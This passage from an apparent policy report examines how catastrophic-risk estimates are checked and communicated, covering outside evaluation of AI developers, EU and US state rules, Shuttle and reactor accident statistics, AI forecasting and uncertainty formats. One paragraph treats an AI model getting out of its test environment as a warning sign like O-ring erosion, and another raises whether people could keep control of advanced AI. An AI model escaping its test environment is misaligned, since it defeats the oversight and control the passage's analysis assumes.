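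Apollo's terms leave OpenAI with considerable control over what Apollo publishes, even without a veto. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

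Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three staff members that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. CNBC quotes one of the two as saying that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

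### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed public rules. Its AI Act obliges the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a numerical range or a word such as "moderate", so they do not have to give a number or an interval.

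The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer sends the full report to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The European Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

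California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the Act does not require any to take part. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but does not require developers to give its probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both this law and the EU's, and uses "systemic risk" for the harms in either.

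New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow the Californian law closely. It requires developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but does not require a numerical risk estimate, an uncertainty interval or an outside reviewer. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual audits from 2028. Auditors are well suited to checking whether a company did what it promised, but few have the skills to judge whether a catastrophe is as unlikely as the company believes.

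California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would set up a public register of AI auditors, through which people could report misconduct. Neither bill would require developers to publish a probability or an uncertainty interval. Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and a register would help with that, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

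The only federal arrangement is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR, the promises are voluntary, and evaluators still have no common set of rules. The accord therefore creates no legal duty to estimate a risk, state its bounds or publish a review. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that Congress should make safety requirements mandatory and that the company would support state laws until it did.

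The table compares these arrangements on five points that mattered in the earlier reviews of reactors and the Kansas laboratory. Only the European rules give anyone outside the company the power to stop a model.

| Test | Anthropic's policy and METR agreement | OpenAI's pilots | EU Code and AI Act | New York and Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No financial interest in Anthropic for formal reviewers, whom the Trust approves | Four outside organisations, under agreements with OpenAI | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Audits in Illinois from 2028; no outside reviewer under RAISE | Promised, without common rules |
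| Access | Close to an employee's, for six METR staff | Separate limits for each assignment | Enough to evaluate the model | None for outsiders under RAISE | Left to the companies |
| Review of the summary | Formal reviewers compare the public and private versions | Not part of the assignments | The AI Office receives the full report | No outside check under RAISE | No specific duty |
| Recorded replies | Not required, though METR published versions before and after corrections | None announced | No public reply required | None under RAISE | No specific duty |
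| Power to stop | None for reviewers; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide | None for evaluators | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Fines under RAISE, but no veto for a reviewer | None |

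## Comparing estimates with what later happened

Once a technology has been in use for a while, anyone can compare a risk estimate with the technology's safety record, even if the developer allows no outside review. But disasters rare enough to be tolerated leave very few cases to count, so a short record can rarely confirm an estimate, though it can show that one was badly wrong.

### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

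NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the probability of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

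To test either figure, multiply it by the number of flights to get the expected number of losses, then work out how likely the actual number would be if the figure were right. With a risk of p on each of n flights, the probability of exactly k losses is

P(k) = n! / [k! (n − k)!] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more | Chance of exactly two |
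|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.68 | 15% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% | 24% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 6.75 | 99% | 2.5% |

The record refutes the managers' figure. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 as under the managers' figure. By Bayes' theorem, someone who was 99.9% sure of the managers' figure, and thought 1 in 100 was the only alternative, should now be 99.6% sure of the engineers' figure.

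The record of two losses does not confirm the engineers' figure, because other figures fit it equally well. Two losses are slightly more likely at a risk of 1 in 50 than at 1 in 100, and would not be very surprising at 1 in 200. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. It leaves out only the risks that would make a record this good or this bad very unlikely.

A record with no losses is even less informative. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had completed 24 Shuttle flights without losing a crew. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would have taken about 67,000 years at the Shuttle's average pace.

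### The evidence before Challenger

Managers could have known before anyone died that their figure was wrong. The range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk per flight.

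NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a manned craft "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA had made the same substitution after an early risk study of the Shuttle. According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Jones, who works at NASA, blames the agency's decision to end such analysis during the Apollo program. One analysis had given Apollo less than a 5% chance of success, and NASA's administrator ended the work because he thought the numbers could do "irreparable harm". Apollo then reached the Moon and lost no crew in space. The estimate was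 probably far too pessimistic, and its failure helped discredit a method that would have been useful for the Shuttle.

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they can test an estimate sooner. On several shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which the ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood how the joint was behaving, so nobody could predict how deep the erosion would go next time.

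Feynman used the same kind of evidence for the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half, so the engineers were fixing problems. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, which makes the risk 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's own engineers estimated the risk of engine failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers, again, at 1 in 100,000.

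### NASA's later estimates

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list the formal estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle crew:

| Date | Risk per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Partial probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) |
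| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Partial PRA, unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRAs, made after Columbia |

The 1983 estimate was made three years before the Challenger accident and has held up well. It implies 3.9 losses in the shuttle's 135 flights, and two shuttles were lost. If the estimate were right, there would be a 26% chance of two or fewer losses.

When NASA lost Columbia, its stated risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 145 per mission. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* pointed out that even if this was correct, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 113 missions was about 55%. People who found the figure reassuring had probably not accounted for the number of missions.

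Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, gave a mean estimate of 1 in 85 for the risk of losing a Shuttle on a flight, with a 90% interval from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They wrote that this "highly agrees with flight history", which was then two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because with only two losses, anything from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18 would have agreed with the history. The analysts also knew about both accidents when they built the model, and it described the Shuttle as it was after NASA had made it safer following those accidents. The only new test was the six remaining flights. All six crews returned, but the chance of that would have been 53% even if the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight.

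NASA then used the model to calculate the risk in earlier years. Benjamin and colleagues put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays figures from the newspaper Florida Today of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By the newspaper's figures, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or the retrospective figures are somewhat too high.

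Hamlin found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) that the risk of flying the Space Shuttle barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell sharply only after the accidents exposed those causes. An average over all 135 flights therefore doesn't describe the risk of any single flight very well.

Benjamin and colleagues also removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that just before Challenger, the true risk was about five times what a thorough PRA would have given at the time. The factor was about ten for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers had developed in a great hurry, and about one for the American Delta, which used parts already tested on an earlier rocket. The researchers suggest adding a safety margin of this kind to risk estimates for new systems, as engineers already do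 for cost and weight. The right margin is hard to choose in advance, but the history clearly shows that a new design needs one.

### Counting core melts

Reactors have a longer record than the Shuttle, but people disagree about what to count. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, left out the Scottish accident but added two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He also counted the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* used a broader definition of core damage and a record that runs to the end of 2021. The last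 two columns apply the same test as for the Shuttle, using the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year:

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 95% interval | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 4% |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400 | 0.7% |
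| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 970 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 14 million |

If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been right for every reactor in the world, even the lowest count of accidents would be surprising. The study's upper bound of 3 in 10,000 fits much better, because it would give each count at least a 6% chance. For the world's reactors, the upper bound would have been a better headline figure than the estimate.

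Rose and Sweeting report that mean estimates in the main later American and German studies ranged from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year. The observed rates fall near the top of that range or above it. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) used a cautious figure of 1 in 10,000 and compared the roughly one accident this implied with the three to five that had happened. Luck could explain part of the gap. If the expected number was 1.5, there was a 19% chance of three or more accidents, but only a 2% chance of five or more.

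### Old designs, other countries and learning

The Reactor Safety Study modelled two American plants, so defenders of nuclear power can fairly object to counting the accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor, against its estimates. They can also object to counting the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent, which melted 50 kilograms of fuel, a small part of the core. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some experts think reactors differ too much for a shared risk figure to mean anything. It also reports the objection that the accident rate does not stay constant, because the industry keeps fixing the faults that accidents reveal. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* likewise says that operators use what they learn in new designs and in upgrades to existing plants.

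Applied strictly, these objections leave almost no data for a test. The United States had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so the record is consistent with the estimate. But the 95% interval for the American rate runs from about 1 in 147,000 to 1 in 670 per reactor-year, so almost any estimate would be consistent with it.

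Learning is easier to measure, because minor accidents are common enough to show a trend. Rose and Sweeting found that in one list of 99 events, the yearly rate of incidents and accidents per reactor fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A shorter list compiled by a newspaper showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Both lists depend on what became public. The longer one includes 54 events in the United States, compared with about 15 implied by the rate elsewhere, but US plants may have reported more. If core melts followed the same trend, a fall by a factor of 2.5 is real progress, but it would reduce the risk from 1 in 3,700 to about 1 in 9,000, still far above one in a million.

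Manufacturers claim far lower risks than that for new designs. Raju lists figures between 1 and 7 in 10 million per reactor-year for the French EPR, the American AP1000 and a Russian reactor in India. Using assumptions that favored the industry, he calculated a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was 1 in 10 million or lower. He found that no reasonable allowance for improving standards or regional differences could explain the difference.

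The accidents happened in older reactors, for which nobody had claimed such a low rate, so the calculation is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems. A manufacturer could reply that the new design is a thousand times safer, and many such reactors would have to run for a long time before anyone could use the record to refute this. Raju makes a stronger argument with the example of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the rest, the chance that 12 would fail together was about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of separate safety systems to reach 1 in 10 million has to show that nothing similar could happen to the new design.

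Benjamin and colleagues defend the Reactor Safety Study differently, arguing that only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk. Chernobyl involved human errors that assessments did not cover, and Three Mile Island involved control-room instruments that the study had not considered. Counting Fukushima alone gives 1 in 15,000, close to the study's estimate. But the study had named small leaks and human error as major risks, so one could equally count Three Mile Island as a known risk, which would give 1 in 7,500. People who live near a reactor are also exposed to every cause of a core melt, including those an assessment missed.

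### Three reactors and one tsunami

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. Dividing the number of site-level accidents by reactor-years gives neither a rate per reactor nor a rate per site. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused all the damage and they assume that accidents are statistically independent.

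Three is the right count for estimating the expected number of damaged cores, and one is the right count for estimating how uncertain the rate is, since three failures with a shared cause carry little more information than one. Treating them as independent makes the interval in the table too narrow and the test against 1 in 20,000 too severe. Counting them as one accident ideally also means counting years of operation by site. If the average site had two reactors, for example, 15,000 reactor-years would be 7,500 site-years, and the same number of accidents would give a rate twice as high.

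Analysts can also check an assessment without waiting for a core melt, by comparing it with ordinary operating experience and with assessments of similar plants. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that assessments assumed plants always met safety requirements, although plant owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and the Callaway plant in Missouri shared a design, yet according to their owners' assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Some differences between twin plants are real, but a 20-fold difference more likely came from the analysts than from the plants, although the comparison cannot show which figure was wrong.

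### Scoring forecasts about AI

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time for the score to be useful. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if humanity survives until 2100, that will barely favor one forecast over another. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Survival would be only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

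The same groups also make forecasts that people can check within a year or two, such as how AI models will score on benchmarks. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, someone who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.90, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence that someone forecasts poorly, because about 1 in 20 of the events a good forecaster puts at 5% should happen.

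Forecasts about AI have scored badly too often, and they have erred in the same direction. According to a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, based on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The failures it lists include the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

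Some of the experts the blogger consulted saw nothing unusual. All measures of AI ability tend to rise together, so a forecaster who underestimated twenty benchmarks between 2022 and 2026 may have made only one mistake, much as Fukushima's three meltdowns had one cause. Others suspected the forecasters' method. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little. In AI, they may have done worse than people who reasoned from a big idea, like the claim that models improve steadily with more computing power.

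Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks may not have underestimated the risk of extinction. Suppose an expert's 3% estimate is the product of a 50% chance that AI will surpass human abilities by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction if it does. Benchmarks provide evidence about the 50%. Even if that figure should have been 100%, the expert's total would only double, to 6%. Experts may disagree mostly about the other factor, which depends on whether people could keep control of such a system. A forecaster who underestimated progress on benchmarks could be too high or too low on that.

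The Delphi study of late 2025 estimated that each of 18 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be below 15%, but because they overlap, it could be much higher. The forecasts also assume business as usual, so they will be harder to compare with what happens if a government acts on them.

Accurate estimates of smaller harms support an estimate of a larger one only if the harms have the same causes. O-ring erosion was good evidence about the risk to Challenger because more of the same erosion would destroy the Shuttle. Losses from AI-assisted fraud are weak evidence about whether humans could lose control of an AI system. A model that gets out of its test environment without doing serious damage is much more like the O-ring erosion, and developers who cite the lack of damage as evidence of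 safety would be repeating the NASA managers' argument.

### AI systems as forecasters

According to Astral Codex Ten, specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on conventional questions, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so AI systems could produce far more forecasts to check against what later happened.

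An extinction forecast, however, combines several kinds of question, and nobody has shown that AI forecasters answer them well. It concerns AI progress, where AI forecasters have made the same mistakes as humans. Telling a system to assume a faster timeline does not help, because it raises all its estimates without working out the consequences. The forecast is also long-term, and the one study of 25-year forecasts that the post cites tested only humans.

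A policymaker would also want to know how the risk would change if, say, governments limited the training of new models. About a year before the post, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions like this than at ordinary ones. Its staff expected the systems to improve gradually but still thought they were behind the best human forecasters.

The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like. In 100,000 replays, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should occur about 100 times, which tests a small probability far better than the record of the Shuttle or the world's reactors has. The replays would measure skill at forecasting Freeciv, though, and nobody yet knows how much of that skill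 would carry over to the real world.

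## Reporting uncertainty to decision-makers and the public

Most readers of a risk estimate will not compare it with an accident record or examine the model behind it. They depend on its authors to describe the uncertainty, which is easy to leave out. The Reactor Safety Study's Executive Summary gave the chance of a core melt without its upper bound. No general rule requires US agencies to report a range.

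### Six ways to report one estimate

Analysts could report the invented reactor estimate from the start, with its mean of 2.7 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, in six ways:

| Format | What readers see | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 2.7 in 100,000 | How far off the figure could be |
| Interval | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, with 90% probability | Which part of the range is most likely |
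| Full distribution | A curve or a list of percentiles | Whether the model behind it is right |
| Calibrated word | "Exceptionally unlikely", defined as below 1% | Whether the risk is 1 in 200 or 1 in a billion |
| Confidence rating | "Medium confidence" | How large the risk is |
| Refusal to quantify | "The evidence does not support an estimate" | Whether the risk is worth worrying about |

Most ways of reporting a risk estimate work better together. A regulator can plan with the mean and use the interval to see how high the risk might be. A confidence rating can cover doubts that the interval leaves out, such as whether the model is sound.

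Refusing to quantify a risk is sometimes honest, but people still have to make the decision, and they may take a number from somewhere else. For example, a figure from a conference remark about the Large Hadron Collider ended up in a law article.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, separates the probability of a finding from the quality of the evidence for it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to do this consistently.

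The likelihood scale has seven main terms: virtually certain (over 99%), very likely (over 90%), likely (over 66%), about as likely as not (33% to 66%), unlikely (under 33%), very unlikely (under 10%) and exceptionally unlikely (under 1%). The categories overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely.

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. Two coins illustrate how confidence differs from probability. If someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got about 5,000 heads, you can have very high confidence that the probability of heads is 50%. You might also estimate 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with very low confidence.

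The likelihood scale suits climate findings, many of which have probabilities between 1% and 99%, but it is almost useless for rare disasters. A reactor meltdown expected once in 200 years and one expected once in a million years are both "exceptionally unlikely" in any given year.

### The European Food Safety Authority's guidance

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight forms that the uncertainty in an assessment can take. Four contain no probability: an unqualified conclusion, a description of a source of uncertainty, a verbal description of its size or direction, and a statement that the assessment is inconclusive. The others are a precise probability, an approximate probability, a probability distribution and a two-dimensional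 distribution.

A two-dimensional distribution separates chance variation from ignorance. Suppose some people eat much more fish than others, and nobody knows exactly how much mercury the fish contains. An assessor could report that 2% of people exceed the safe dose, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 6%. The 2% reflects differences between people, and the interval reflects what the assessor doesn't know.

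EFSA also writes for three levels of reader, which it calls entry, informed and technical. Communicators write for the first two, and the scientists who did the assessment write for the third. This seems sensible, since a toxicologist may need the whole distribution and a shopper may need one sentence. But only about a tenth of the more than 500 assessments and reports EFSA publishes each year come with a press release or other supporting material. Hart and colleagues admit that the evidence on how to communicate uncertainty is limited and some of their advice rests on judgement.

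Institutions also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, on which "likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for EFSA and 60% to 90% for NATO. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for less than 10%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%, a range that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) used in an experiment in *Verbal probabilities*.

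### How readers interpret the words

Defining a word does not make readers use the definition. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought those authors could have meant.

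One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. The table compares the median best estimates of the first two groups with those of the last two:

| Term | IPCC definition | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
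| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numerical range, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the range in the sentence cut the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Access to the table of definitions helped less. Even with the table, only 6% of volunteers gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%.

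The results for the two unlikely terms may overstate how badly readers misunderstand them. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get enough examples, and some are hard to follow. One says it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who loses track of the negatives, or answers from what they already believe about heat waves, will give a high number even if they understand "very unlikely".

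A later study found much the same problem around the world. Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries tested more than 11,000 volunteers in 17 languages, according to Fordham University, where he works. Most people read "very likely" as about 70%. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definitions.

These errors become much larger when the intended probability is small. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled earlier studies and found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. European drug leaflets use the word for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, so the average reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

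Two readers could also agree with a sentence in a report but disagree about the risk, because they interpret its words differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, notes that one person may consistently take "likely" to mean at least 50% while another takes it to mean at least 75%.

### Whether ranges reduce trust

Officials and scientists often worry that people will trust a number less if it comes with a range. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that this effect is small. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to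 1,555,000) or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across all four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people behind the number. In the fourth experiment, which used immigration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the number less, but they reacted to the range the same way as everyone else.

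Small changes in format affected how much readers trusted the number. Those who saw that unemployment had fallen by 116,000 "(±99,000)" trusted it less than those who saw no uncertainty. Showing the same uncertainty as a range from 17,000 to 215,000, next to the 116,000, did not reduce trust. Writing "an estimated 116,000" didn't either, but only because readers didn't notice that it meant the figure was uncertain.

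The researchers also tested their findings on the live BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, visitors saw one of three versions of an article reporting that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The analysis covered 1,531 readers who clicked through to a short survey. Those who had seen the range rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than those who had seen 3.9% alone (3.56 against 3.31 out of 7). The researchers found no difference in trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

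The BBC readers had chosen to take part, and about three-quarters of them were men. They already trusted the statisticians, with an average rating of 5.28. The three group sizes given in the paper also add up to only 1,453. This probably doesn't affect the result, but a reviewer should catch such errors.

A range without a stated probability is also easy to manipulate, because an author who wants an estimate to look precise can choose a 68% interval and leave out the confidence level. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed people one of three ranges around the unemployment figure of 1,484,000. The narrowest had a 68% confidence level, the middle one 95% and the widest 99.99%, so all three described the same uncertainty. Participants weren't shown these percentages, and they rated the figure as about equally uncertain whichever range they saw. Even specialists can easily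 confuse the levels, and the paper itself attaches them to the wrong ranges in one place.

Official statistics describe the present or the recent past, and people might react differently to forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They told 2,309 people in Britain either how many people had died per day in the past week or how many were forecast to die per day in the next. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding the range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure or in the people who produced it. But another study they cite found that people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths had less trust in scientists in general.

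None of this research tested probabilities of unprecedented events. Anyone could check the forecast of COVID-19 deaths against the reported number a week later, and statisticians had experience with similar forecasts. Nobody has that experience with human extinction. The widest range in the experiments, 17,000 to 215,000, spans a factor of 13, while an honest interval for the probability of an AI catastrophe might span a factor of 1,000 or more. Readers could reasonably conclude from such an interval that the experts don't know. The experiments also measured whether people trusted a number, and a format can preserve that trust even when the number is unreliable.

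### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn argues that experts on AI risk should report Belief (what the evidence supports) and Plausibility (what it does not exclude) as well as a probability. In his example of a die with three unseen faces, Belief was 1/6, Plausibility was 4/6 and the probability was 1/3.

He calculates them from a person's certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1:

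Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The table applies these formulas to the die and to the two experts mentioned earlier, who both gave AI a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe:

| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

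The first expert thinks the case against catastrophe is fairly strong, while the second has almost no evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The answers could help explain disagreements. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of "skeptics" put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, if the skeptics were half certain that no catastrophe would happen and the concerned group were almost entirely ignorant. They would then disagree mainly about the evidence against a catastrophe, and would need to discuss that evidence.

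The probability formula is the weak point because it ignores I, which amounts to assuming that the unknown part will turn out like the known part. That is a reasonable guess for the die, half of which is visible, but the nearly ignorant expert is extending a ratio of 1 to 3 from the known 0.4% to the unknown 99.6%. If this expert split the ignorance evenly instead, the probability would be almost 50%. So the second triplet gives 25% only under a particular rule for handling ignorance, which an expert who knows so little has no obvious reason to adopt.

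### Why a decision still needs one number

A Bayesian, who uses probability for ignorance as well as for chance, would reply that the decision still needs a single probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a particular accident happened. On average, it is worth buying if the accident's probability is above 10%. The nearly ignorant expert's Belief of 0.1% and Plausibility of 99.7% are far apart on either side of that threshold. A minister who buys the safeguard because the accident is plausible, or declines because the evidence is weak, has in effect chosen a probability above or below 10%.

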